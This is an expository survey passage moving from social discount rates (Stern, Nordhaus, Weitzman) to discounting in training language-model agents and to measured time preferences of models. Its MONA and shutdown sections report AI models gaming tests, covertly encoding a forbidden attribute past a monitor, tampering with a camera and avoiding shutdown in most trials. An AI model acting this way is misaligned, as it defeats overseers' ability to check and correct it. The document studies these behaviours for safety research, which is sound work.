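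Separate consumption doesn't remove the conflict by itself. Pakhnin describes a theorem by Zuber that rules out a stationary and consistent ranking here too if the members' discount factors differ and their weights stay fixed. Contracts between the members help. The impatient member borrows from the patient one and repays later, and the debt reflects how much each has already consumed. A planner who returned to equal weights every period would in effect cancel the debt.

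Truman Bewley showed that under the resulting plan, everyone except the most patient member ends up with almost nothing in the long run, even if the differences in patience are tiny. In Robert Becker's model, where people can't borrow against their future wages, the most patient still end up owning all the capital, but the others keep their wages.

### When the members change

Contracts don't help with a shared climate or fish stock, and over long periods the group's members change. Millner and Heal imagine a country that discovers enough oil for several generations and invests the proceeds in public goods. In every generation, some citizens care a lot about their descendants and others care little. Each generation decides how much oil to extract by weighing the views of the people then alive. Nobody in that generation spent the earlier proceeds, so, unlike in Ada's case, no one's weight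 ought to have shrunk.

Millner and Heal therefore think time invariance describes such a country better, even though its plans won't last. They don't claim it is the right way to decide. A planner could be consistent by adding up the lifetime utilities of everyone ever born, with fixed weights, but the present generation would then have to ignore its own opinion of how much its descendants matter.

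Feng and Ke, whose work Pakhnin also describes, instead weaken unanimity. Their planner has to respect a preference only if everyone in every generation shares it. This frees the planner to reject the proposal that adds 47, takes away 140 and adds 100. All the members alive today want it, but those alive next period object because they would lose 140 to gain 100 a period later.

Feng and Ke prove that, with finitely many generations and a shared utility function, the planner can use any constant discount factor above that of the least patient member and still give everyone in every generation some weight. A factor of 0.7 is therefore acceptable after all. But the planner must then sometimes overrule everyone now alive, which an elected government would find hard.

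### Stern, Nordhaus and the Ramsey rule

When governments assess a dam or a climate policy, they usually discount consumption or money, not well-being. The Ramsey rule links the discount rate for consumption to the rate for well-being. It is named after Frank Ramsey, who objected to discounting later well-being.

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for consumption, ρ is the discount rate for well-being (pure time preference), and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The number η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 2, a 1% rise in consumption makes an extra unit worth about 2% less.

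Suppose a society gives up one unit of consumption and invests it for a year at a return of r. By then people are richer by g, so each unit is worth about ηg less to them, and the planner discounts it by a further ρ for the delay. The investment breaks even if r = ρ + ηg.

In 2007 the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus published opposite conclusions about how fast to cut emissions, largely because they discounted differently. Stern thought that only the chance that future generations won't exist could justify discounting their well-being, and he set this discount rate, ρ, at 0.1%. Nordhaus wanted the rate to reflect people's actual choices, so he derived a ρ of 1.5% from an average market return of 5.5%. The rates, the weights on well-being and the carbon costs below are from Pakhnin, and the other figures are calculated from them.

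| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, ρ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Allowance for growth, ηg | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Discount rate for consumption, r | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Weight on well-being in 100 years | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Value today of 1 million in 100 years | 249,000 | 4,700 |
| Estimated damage per ton emitted in 2020 | $299.60 | $35.30 |

An η of 1 with growth of 1.3% would give Stern's allowance for growth, and an η of 2 with growth of 2% would give Nordhaus's. The ethical argument is mostly about ρ, but ρ accounts for only a third of the gap between their discount rates. With Stern's ρ and Nordhaus's allowance for growth, the rate would be 4.1% and the million would be worth 18,000 today, much closer to Nordhaus's figure than to Stern's.

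Market data can't settle the value of ρ either, since a return of 5.5% fits any ρ and ηg that add up to it. A defender of Nordhaus can say that a government shouldn't put money into a climate project that returns 2% if other investments return 5.5%, because those could leave later generations richer. This holds only if someone makes those investments and passes on the proceeds. A defender of Stern can reply that market returns reflect how people treat their own future income, and that people not yet born don't take part in the market.

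### Averaging over uncertain rates

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that a government unsure of the right discount rate should average the discount factors for the plausible rates rather than the rates themselves. Suppose the rate will be either 1% or 7% forever, with even odds. A million received in 100 years is worth about 370,000 today at 1% and about 1,200 at 7%. The average of these two values is about 185,000, which corresponds to a single rate of 1.7%. At the average rate of 4%, the million would be worth only about 20,000.

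| Years until the payment | Single rate with the same value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 1.4% |

The calculation is the same as for the committee, with two possible rates in place of two members. At 7%, distant payments are worth almost nothing, so nearly all the expected value comes from the 1% case. Similarly, an official who gave even odds to Stern's 1.4% and Nordhaus's 5.5% would discount a payment in 100 years at about 2.1%, which is below the midpoint of 3.45%.

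The result depends on what the government averages. Suppose it averages the future value of one unit invested today. After 100 years, that unit grows to 2.7 at 1% and 868 at 7%, an average of 435. A project needs a return of about 6.3% to match this average, so the same uncertainty now seems to justify a high rate.

One way to decide between the two answers is to ask how much an extra unit would be worth to people in each case. By the Ramsey rule, a low rate often goes with slow growth. People would then be poorer and an extra unit would matter more to them, which favors Weitzman's answer. This argument doesn't apply if the uncertainty is unrelated to growth.

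### Constant and declining official rates

Governments differ in whether they let the discount rate fall with delay. The US Office of Management and Budget's 2023 guidance sets a constant rate of 2%, while the British Treasury's rates fall in two steps. According to Webb, several other European countries also use declining rates. These policies give very different present values for a payment of 1 million in 100 years.

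| Rule | Value today |
|---|---|
| Constant 2% (United States, 2023 guidance) | 138,000 |
| 3.5%, then 3%, then 2.5% (United Kingdom) | 50,800 |
| Constant 3.5%, for comparison | 32,100 |

The decline in the British rates raises the value by more than half compared with a constant 3.5%. But the American figure is still almost three times as high, because the British rates stay above 2% throughout the 100 years and average about 3%. A declining schedule therefore does not necessarily give the distant future more weight than a constant rate does, and for a project that lasts a century the level of the rates can matter more than whether they decline.

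### Inconsistency or learning?

The British schedule counts delays from the date of each decision, which can reverse a plan, as it did with the project that could yield 100 in 80 years or 103 in 81. Pakhnin cites Newell and Pizer's objection that "time inconsistency" is a misleading term when the discount rate declines because of uncertainty. In their view, the term applies only if the government knows for certain today that it will depart from its plan.

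Suppose again that the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, and that a project can yield either 100 in year 50 or 102 in year 51. Today the government slightly prefers the 102. By year 50 it has observed interest rates for half a century. If the rate has turned out to be 1%, the 102 is worth 101 in year 50, so the government waits. If the rate has turned out to be 7%, the 102 is worth only 95, so the government takes the 100. It could have written down both responses today, so either choice follows a plan that depends on what it learns.

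Now suppose the government learns nothing but starts again with even odds in year 50. It then values the 102 at 98, so it takes the 100. The committee makes the same mistake when it goes back to equal weights.

In one case, the passing of time provides the information. Suppose the two rates represent the risk that the world ends, so that it survives each year with a probability of either 1/1.01 or 1/1.07. If the world still exists after 50 years, the odds favor the lower risk by about 95 to 5. The government's one-year discount factor is then 0.987, exactly what it had expected to use between years 50 and 51, so it still prefers the 102. Jackson and Yariv mention a related result by Sozou, who showed that uncertainty about a constant risk can produce hyperbolic discounting.

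Whether a declining schedule is inconsistent depends on why it declines and how the government revises it. Webb notes that some advocates defend declining rates because people in experiments discount that way. Neither that defense nor pooling citizens who differ in patience gives a government reason to expect new information. Fifty years of data could show whether the return on capital is nearer 1% or 7%, but not whether Stern or Nordhaus was right about how much the well-being of later generations should count.

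## Language-model agents trained on delayed reward

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning also have to decide how much a later reward counts, and nearly all of them choose not to discount it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these choices. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the usual Markov decision process, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token. An episode is one complete attempt, which ends when the model marks its answer as finished or reaches a length limit. Often the only reward comes at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

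A language-model agent works in turns. It writes a command, such as a search or a calendar change, reads the result, and then writes the next command. The reward usually comes after the last turn.

### The end of the episode as a horizon

With a discount factor of γ = 1, total reward stays finite here because every episode ends. A reward counts the same whenever it comes within the episode, but anything that happens afterward is left out of the total. An agent whose program repair will cause trouble next month therefore gets the same reward as one that repairs the program properly, unless the final check detects the difference.

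Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that knows its lifetime and weights rewards in the same way. But a language model partly controls when its episode ends, because it can declare the task complete.

A single reward at the end also gives little information about which turns helped. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, observes that such a reward becomes less informative as tasks require more steps. Researchers have responded by building signals for individual steps.

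### What a discount would change

If success is worth 1 and comes at turn T, a discount factor of γ per turn gives turn t a credit of γ^(T−t). At γ = 0.95, the first turn gets a credit of 0.63 if success comes at turn 10, and 0.135 if it comes at turn 40.

Discounting reward by a factor γ per turn can change which method the agent learns. Suppose a quick method takes 10 turns and works 60% of the time, while a careful one takes 40 turns and works 90% of the time. At γ = 0.95, the quick method is worth 0.38 at the first turn and the careful one 0.12. The careful method is worth more only if γ is above about 0.987.

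The effect also depends on what counts as a period. If a developer applied a factor of 0.95 per token instead of per turn, a success 100 tokens later would be worth less than 1% of its full value. Even a factor of 0.999 per token leaves 37% of the value after 1,000 tokens and almost nothing after 10,000.

For some tasks, a discount matches what the user wants. If a result loses 5% of its value with every turn, 0.95 is the right discount factor. But someone who needs a flight booked by tonight doesn't care whether the agent takes 10 turns or 40. A developer might still use a discount to make learning more stable or to save computation, and the agent would then learn a preference for speed that the user doesn't share.

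Yang and colleagues suggest discounting as a simple way to shorten answers, but say that developers have hardly tried it. Developers more often keep γ at 1 and penalize length directly. ThinkPrune gives no reward to answers above a length limit and lowers the limit in stages. DAPO applies a penalty that grows as an answer runs further over the limit. Neither method penalizes answers within the limit, whereas discounting gives a higher reward to the shorter of any two correct answers.

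### ProCredit and the cost of a discount

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, tested how a discount affects language-model agents. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model, with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, on AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps in which an agent carries out a user's requests. Software checks whether the apps end up in the right state. Training used 90 tasks and a limit of 50 turns.

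ProCredit was compared mainly with GRPO, a common training method. The model attempts each task several times (eight in ProCredit's training), and GRPO makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, there is no difference in reward for GRPO to learn from. Suppose a user wants to move a wake-up alarm earlier and turn off two other alarms. If one attempt reads the list of alarms and stops, while another moves the wake-up alarm and turns off one of the others, both get 0, so GRPO does not favor the second.

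ProCredit reruns the checks after every turn and rewards the turn for any increase in the fraction passed. With three checks, each one newly passed is worth 0.167, and full success adds 1 at the end. A turn's credit depends on the total reward from that turn onward and on how the whole attempt compares with other attempts.

Suppose a successful attempt reads the list, makes the three changes and then declares the task complete. With γ = 1, the sum at the first turn is 1.5, whether the agent reads the list once or twice before changing anything. With γ = 0.95, the sum is 1.27 if the agent reads the list once and 1.20 if it reads it twice. Ma and colleagues call this reduction a length tax, and prove that inserting a turn that changes nothing lowers the credit of earlier turns by 5% of the discounted value of the rewards still to come. The reduction is the same whether the extra turn is useless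 or prevents a mistake.

The table shows the percentage of 168 test tasks that the agents completed, averaged over three training runs. GiGPO, another method, here used the same progress rewards but compared turns that had passed the same checks.

| Method | 4 billion | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| ProCredit, γ = 1 | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 65.1 |
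| GiGPO, γ = 1 | 64.7 | 75.3 | 74.4 |
| GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | 64.5 | 69.8 | 57.0 |

Discounting lowered ProCredit's score by about 3, 10 and 13 points at the three model sizes, from smallest to largest. With the discount, the largest model completed fewer tasks than the smallest. Results varied a lot between discounted runs, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points for the largest model, but discounting also caused similarly large drops for GiGPO at the two larger sizes.

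To find the cause, Ma and colleagues looked at the 456 groups in which every attempt had succeeded. With γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 94.1% of these groups for the smallest model, 94.2% for the middle one and 91.9% for the largest. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, the shares fell to 5.0%, 6.3% and 15.5%. If length made no difference, the shortest of eight attempts would have the highest average credit about 12.5% of the time.

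The discounted agents learned to use fewer turns. Ma and colleagues sorted the test tasks by how often GRPO-trained agents completed them, and reported the results for the two smaller models.

| Model and tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Completed, γ = 1 | Completed, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4 billion, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
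| 4 billion, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9 billion, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9 billion, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| 9 billion, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the discount removed turns needed for the medium and hard tasks. They also say that success on easy tasks hardly changed, but this is true only of the smaller model. The 9-billion-parameter model lost almost 7 points on those tasks.

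The preference for short successes explains only part of the loss. When Ma and colleagues discounted only the groups in which every attempt succeeded, the 9-billion-parameter model completed 73.6% of tasks and the 35-billion-parameter model 74.3%. This accounts for a little under half of the full loss in the smaller model and about a third in the larger one. The rest came from discounting groups that contained failures.

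The experiment compares only two values of γ, and 0.95 is a steep discount for tasks of 20 or 30 turns. A success 20 turns later keeps 36% of its credit at 0.95 but 82% at 0.99, so a milder discount might do less harm. That might not help with methods such as GRPO, which rescale the scores within each group of attempts. Suppose a group has only two attempts, one that succeeds in 10 turns and one that succeeds in 40. With γ = 0.999, their first turns get credits of 0.991 and 0.962, but rescaling makes them differ as much as a success and a failure would.

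The discounted version of ProCredit also mixed two objectives, because Ma and colleagues left the comparison between whole attempts undiscounted. The test counted completed tasks regardless of how many turns they took, which matches γ = 1. An operator who pays for every turn might prefer the discounted 4-billion-parameter model on easy tasks, where it used 16% fewer turns and lost less than one point. In Wang and colleagues' walking tests of AdaGamma, some constant discount factors below 0.99 improved undiscounted scores, so discounting can help learning in other settings.

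With the larger models, ProCredit's advantage over other methods is much smaller than the effect of γ. It beat the best method that used only final rewards by 4.1 points with the smallest model, 1.2 with the middle one and 0.2 with the largest. On another 417 test tasks, some with unfamiliar apps, the margins were 3.9, 0.7 and 1.4 points. In a second environment, ToolSandbox, it beat GRPO by 2 to 4 points, but on only 21 test tasks.

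### Credit on three timescales

ProCredit needs checks that software can rerun in the middle of a task. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, instead use the environment's replies to the agent. Their method, EFCA, scores each action on three timescales:

- Long run: the discounted return from the rewards that follow.
- Short run: +1 if the immediate reply shows progress, such as "You open ...", −1 if it shows failure, such as "Nothing happens", and 0 otherwise.
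- Medium run: −1 if all of the last few replies show failure, a smaller penalty if none shows progress, and 0 otherwise.

EFCA multiplies the long-run return by a weight:

weight = 1 + λ × (α × short-run score + β × medium-run score)

The weight also has a lower and an upper limit. Huo and colleagues varied λ, α and β separately and got the best results at λ = 0.4, α = 1.5 and β = 0.8. Without the limits, the weight at these values would multiply the return by 1.6 for an action that makes progress and by 0.08 for a failed action at the end of a run of failures.

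The weights on the timescales are fixed, but the short-run and medium-run scores only rescale the long-run return, unlike in the weighted sums of Krass and colleagues. If an attempt earns no reward, every return is zero, and rescaling leaves it at zero. A useful action in that attempt then gets no more credit than a useless one, whereas ProCredit would reward the useful action.

Huo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In ALFWorld, an agent does household chores in a text-based world, with up to 50 steps. In WebShop, the agent has up to 30 steps to find and buy a product that fits a description. The table shows success rates in percent. GraphGPO is the strongest competitor.

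| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 1.5 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| GiGPO | 90.9 | 94.3 | 73.8 | 78.4 |
| GraphGPO | 92.7 | 95.3 | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| EFCA | 95.3 | 96.0 | 75.9 | 78.9 |

EFCA did best on ALFWorld, though only narrowly with the larger model. It did worse than GraphGPO on WebShop, although it had the highest score for how well the purchase matched the description, with 89.8 and 89.1 against GraphGPO's 89.3 and 86.9. Huo and colleagues also report gains over a method called HGPO, but these are doubtful because they print identical HGPO results for both model sizes.

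It is also unclear how much each timescale contributes. On ALFWorld, the smaller model scored 91.0 without the medium-run score, 91.4 without the short-run score, and 92.0 with no reweighting. Each score seems to help only in combination with the other, but these three results differ by no more than the usual variation between runs.

### Leaving foresight to an overseer

ProCredit and EFCA are meant to help an agent learn plans whose reward comes late. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent an agent from learning some of these plans, because they can involve reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through behavior its designers wouldn't want. When reward hacking takes several steps, each step may look harmless, and early steps can make the evaluation of later ones unreliable. Ordinary training gives the early steps credit for the later reward they prepared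 for, and setting γ = 0 removes that credit.

An agent with γ = 0 would normally be of little use for long tasks. The method's full name, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, describes the remedy. Each step maximizes

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Suppose an agent can have 10 now or 12 next period. With γ = 0 it takes the 10. If an overseer expects waiting to pay off and gives it an approval of 11, the agent waits. Training would teach it to wait even if the 12 never came, because only the overseer's forecast counts.

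The overseer's forecast replaces the next state's value in Bellman's equation, a value that an ordinary agent learns from experience. Pitis showed that even γ = 0 can fit the best policy if the designer already knows that value and builds it into the reward. Farquhar and colleagues accept a rough human estimate instead, because they want the agent to learn only plans that the overseer can understand.

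The MONA paper also proves that an ordinary agent has an incentive, when it acts, to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, immediate reward and approval. A MONA agent may still have a reason to mislead the overseer about the current action, but not to prepare a later deception.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in two language tasks with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and in a simple grid world. In each comparison, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards. In the language tasks, the only difference was whether the reward for the second step also counted toward the first.

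In the programming task, the model first wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It got one reward for writing valid and correct tests, and then another for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were too easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better. The task is somewhat artificial, because Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to program badly at first so that training had something to improve.

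In the other language task, the model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality indirectly, even though a monitor penalized any mention of it. Changing only the stated nationality made its decisions much worse. With MONA, the same change had no effect, and the decisions were about as accurate as they could be without information about nationality.

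The grid world allowed longer plans. An agent had to push one block into a hole in view of a camera, but it could earn more by interfering with the camera. Farquhar and colleagues varied the training horizon, which is the number of steps over which the agent is trained to maximize reward. MONA uses a horizon of one step. Longer horizons made interference more likely. When they added noise to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without interference, but a designer would have to find it.

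The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result. The model learned to influence that copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

*MONA*'s three tests are small, and the two with language models have only two steps. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) continues the grid-world work with more realistic overseers. It replaces the exact approval with noisy or mistaken versions and with approval learned from examples. One learned model predicts the probability of intended behavior, and another predicts the probability of unwanted behavior. The experiments also vary the horizon and the number of examples, but they don't use language models.

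### What short-sightedness costs

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA agents to earn less reward than ordinary ones, almost by definition. Their example is a move the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, which top players first thought was a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move, so a MONA agent would have found it hard to learn. Winning is well defined in Go, so a plan that wins is good even if nobody understands it, but when the reward is flawed, an incomprehensible plan may be either brilliant or harmful.

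In January 2025, MONA's developers thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They expected monitoring to become less reliable as systems improved, because an agent trained against a monitor can learn to avoid detection.

MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. For example, a model can still learn to tell users what they want to hear. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough to evaluate. MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates, so a model trained with γ = 0 may still pursue long-term aims that it acquired in other ways.

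### Patience and shutdown

An agent that values later rewards may also care whether it keeps running. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence whether people shut it down.

Suppose an agent expects a reward of 1 in every later period if it keeps running and 0 if people shut it down. People have one chance to shut it down, before the next period, and the probability that they do is 50% if the agent does nothing and 10% if it interferes. Interfering raises its chance of running by 40 percentage points, and running is worth γ/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor per period.

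| γ | Value of continuing to run | Highest cost the agent would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3.6 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 39.6 |

With γ = 1 and 20 periods left in the episode, the agent would give up as much as 8 units of reward. An agent that maximized MONA's objective would give up none unless the overseer approved of the interference. If the reward for running were −1 per period instead, a patient agent would give up just as much to make people shut it down.

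Thornley wants agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the assumptions of a basic theorem of Thornley's about such agents:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
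- A higher chance of the better of two prospects is never worse.
- Moving probability between prospects that it likes equally makes no difference.
- It predicts its own later choices and plans backwards from them.
- It cares about what happens after an attempt to influence the button, not about the attempt itself.

Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one. The theorem supports a claim about patience only if we also assume that the agent makes a sacrifice now and receives the benefit later.

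### Objections to the shutdown argument

Thorstad accepts the theorem but denies that it shows much about catastrophes. In a catastrophe, people would presumably ask the agent to shut down, which the theorem leaves out. He compares the agent to his dog, which prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it, but drops it when asked. A request can also change what the agent believes. If people urgently want the agent to stop, continuing is probably worse than it thought, so it may now prefer to shut down. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also object to resisting a request, which contradicts the theorem's last assumption.

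Thornley argues that it is hard to build agents that always do what we want and to train them not to interfere with the button. Thorstad replies that an agent can be imperfect in this way without being so indifferent to people that it ignores an urgent warning and causes a catastrophe.

This objection is more about whether the agent prefers to be shut down than about the effect of patience. If the agent in the example concludes from a request that running will bring −1 per period, then with a γ of 0.99 it is willing to give up 39.6 to be shut down. The objection is also weaker in ordinary cases. An agent that gives some weight to people's wishes may still think a particular request is a mistake, and the more patient it is, the more it stands to lose by complying.

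Thorstad also discusses a result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that depends on the agent being highly patient. They consider an agent that can either shut down or continue in a situation it never encountered in training. If shutting down is best under some reward function, we can make another by swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward of a state the agent can keep returning to. Shutting down is no longer best under the new function if γ is high enough. When there are many such states, most reward functions that fit the training favor continuing.

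Krakovna and Kramar's conclusion that the agent will probably continue depends on assuming that it is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad finds this assumption implausible. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it has never seen one. Similarly, a model that has learned to honor shutdown requests may do so in new situations.

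Experiments with language models don't yet show whether patience makes a model more likely to avoid shutdown. In a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad describes, thirteen models worked through mathematics problems and learned partway that they were about to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions eliminated the behavior in the three models they tested. The models may have avoided shutdown only because they had a task to finish. Neither study compared models trained with different time horizons.

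### Removing the trade-off between short and long lives

Thornley's proposed solution is to give the agent preferences only between histories of the same length. The agent then has no exchange rate between a short life and a long one, so it has no reason to pay for either. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in this way in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays the end of the game. They measured neutrality by

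−Σ Pr(length) × log₂ Pr(length)

With two possible lengths, this measure is 1 if the agent makes both equally likely and 0 if it always chooses the same one. A second measure, usefulness, is the share of available coins the agent collects given the length it ends up with. The agents scored close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad objects that an agent can get a perfect usefulness score and still perform badly. Suppose the short game offers 1 coin and the long game offers 10. An ordinary agent extends the game and collects 10. A neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 5.5, yet it also gets a perfect score. The loss grows without limit as the long game offers more coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely an ordinary agent is to resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks existing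 arguments have not established that likelihood.

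## The time preferences that language models state

A developer who trains a language model with γ = 1 still doesn't know whether the model will choose money now or more money later. To find out, researchers use a method from behavioral economics in which they ask the model to make many choices between a smaller, sooner payment and a larger, later one. From its answers, they work out how quickly a payment loses value with delay.

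### From choices to a curve

Suppose a researcher offers a model $1,000 now or a larger sum in a year, and raises the larger sum until the model chooses it. If the model switches at $1,250, its choice implies that a dollar in a year is worth 1,000/1,250, or 0.8, of a dollar now. Repeating this with other delays gives more points on the discount curve, and the researcher then checks which formula fits them best. The table compares two formulas that agree at one year.

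| Delay in years (t) | Exponential weight, 0.8^t | Sum needed to wait | Hyperbolic weight, 1/(1 + 0.25t) | Sum needed to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | $1,250 | 0.80 | $1,250 |
| 2 | 0.64 | $1,563 | 0.67 | $1,500 |
| 5 | 0.33 | $3,052 | 0.44 | $2,250 |

All the choices start from the same date, so the curve can show whether they are stationary, but not whether the model would keep to a plan.

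An early study, *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), estimated yearly discount rates of roughly 170% to 220% for OpenAI's GPT. At 200%, a dollar a year away is worth 33 cents now. The rate was higher for prompts in languages whose grammar marks the future strongly. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted hyperbolic discount curves to models' choices about $1,000 due in one month to 50 years. It also checked whether the models valued money less the later it came, and whether they preferred some money to none. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tested directly for the reversal that people show with $100 and $110, without fitting a curve.

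Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compared the exponential and hyperbolic formulas. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For GPT-4o, a hyperbola fitted the answers closely and an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale, while the exponential fit got worse. The main analysis leaves out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

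Mazeika and colleagues infer that the larger models place considerable weight on the future, because a hyperbola falls slowly at long delays. But a curve can fall slowly at long delays and still give the future little weight. The hyperbola 1/(1+t), with t in years, gives a payment in five years a weight of 0.17, while an exponential discounter with a yearly factor of 0.95 gives it 0.77. The hyperbola gives more weight than the exponential only to payments at least almost 90 years away.

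### Does one rate fit every delay?

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) looked for a single interest rate that would explain a model's choices at every delay. Their prompt begins "You're making a choice for a user" and offers $100 now or a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. They asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half the trials, and found the yearly rate between 0% and 20% that best fit the model's choices.

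A reliability score measures how well that rate fits. A model that always switches exactly where the rate requires scores 1, and one that chose by coin toss would score about 0.5. The table shows 7 of the 16 models. Its last column gives the amount in five years that is worth $100 now at the fitted rate, compounded continuously.

| Model | Yearly rate | Reliability | Sum in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
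| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 | $121 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | $128 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | $130 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 | $140 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.75 | $145 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | $176 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | $177 |

Newer models tended to be more reliable, and GPT-5's choices come close to exponential discounting. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's choices fit a single rate less well, partly because it was more impatient at the one-month delay. This looks like present bias, but Fish and colleagues note that it would also appear if the model assumed that waiting involves some cost or trouble. Suppose a user discounts at 5% a year and also wants $1 for the trouble of waiting. A researcher who ignored the $1 would infer a yearly rate of about 17% from the one-month choice and 5.2% from the five-year choice.

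A model's choices don't always form a sensible curve. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, varied both the delay and the premium, which is the percentage by which the later payment exceeds the sooner one. They then fitted this formula to the choices:

probability of waiting = σ(b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × premium)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. For an ordinary discounter, b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive, so a longer delay requires a larger premium. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B showed the reverse and required a smaller premium for longer delays. If a hypothetical model required 20% extra to wait three months but only 10% to wait a year, a dollar in three months would be worth $0.83 now and a dollar in a year $0.91. No constant discount factor below 1 can make the later dollar worth more.

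The larger Qwen3-8B did require more for longer delays, though it discounted little over short ones. Models chose more consistently in Tak and colleagues' general tests of rationality when they reasoned in writing before answering, but Qwen3-4B got the effect of delay wrong even with this reasoning.

### Can an instruction set the rate?

A model's own rate matters less if it will use whatever rate the user gives it. Fish and colleagues tested this by adding a yearly interest rate between 1% and 20% to the prompt and offering sums just above and just below the point where the model should switch from one payment to the other. The 15 models tested this way chose correctly 94% to 100% of the time. A user can therefore set a fixed trade-off for a single choice between two payments by stating the rate in the prompt.

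Vaguer instructions worked less well. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented". They gave each model a numbered list of eight choices involving about 20 cents, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked for the number of the first choice where it would take the later payment. They converted the answers into discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95, so the two instructions could change a model's factor by at most 0.33.

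Only DeepSeek-reasoner and xAI's Grok-3-mini came close to that difference. Both were also more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a national disaster. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. No model's choices varied clearly with the country it was supposed to live in.

Grok-3 and Google's Gemma failed this test by giving the same answer every time, as if they had a fixed trade-off that instructions couldn't change. GPT-4o and a small Llama model failed by giving scattered answers, even to the same prompt. The format may also have contributed, because models had to reply with only a number, which makes it hard to work through eight choices unless the model can reason first. The two models that passed were the ones with a reasoning ability.

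### Finding and changing a preference inside a model

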